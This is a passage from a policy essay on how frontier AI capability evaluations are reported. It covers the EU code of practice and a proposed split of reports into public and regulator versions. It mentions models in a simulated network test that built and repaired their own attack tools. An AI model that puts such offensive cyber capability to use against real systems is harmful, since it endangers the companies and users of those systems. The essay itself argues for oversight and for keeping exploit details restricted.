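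The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) has more legal weight, because developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. For models with systemic risk, signatories agree to elicit a model's capabilities as well as realistic attackers could, and to give evaluators enough computing power for long runs and repeats. In principle, that addresses Brown's worry about $100 tests. But the code does not require results at several budgets, so a developer can comply while reporting a single score. Regulators could add that requirement without new research, since AISI already tests at several budgets.

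### The public version and the regulators' version

Under the EU code, signatories send a full report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and publish a summary where the public needs one to assess or reduce the risks. A frontier report could similarly divide its contents between regulators and the public.

| | Public | Regulators and vetted evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Results | The curve, with costs rounded for the most dangerous capabilities | The cost, duration and outcome of every run |
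| Setup | Types of tools used, and whether safeguards were on | Prompts, scaffold and code |
| Attack | What the model achieved | Complete logs of how it did so |
| Differences from real use | All of them, with their likely direction | The same, with any evidence of their size |
| Missing evidence | What the testers withheld, and whether the conclusion depends on it | Nothing withheld |

With the complete logs, a regulator can check whether the public line follows from the evidence, for example by recounting the successes or looking for runs that the testers left out. The public can't do this, so the value of the public version depends on who checked it against the logs.

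Anthropic has begun to give METR the kind of access its own employees have. The company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. It requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. These arrangements are voluntary, and Anthropic chose the evaluators. A regulator with its own right to the full version would not depend on the company's goodwill.

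Most of the Zero Energy results could go in the public version, because the network is a simulation and no real company has its exact layout. The tools the models built are more sensitive. Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. If one of those tools exploits a flaw in software that real companies use, the details should stay in the regulators' version until customers have installed a fix.
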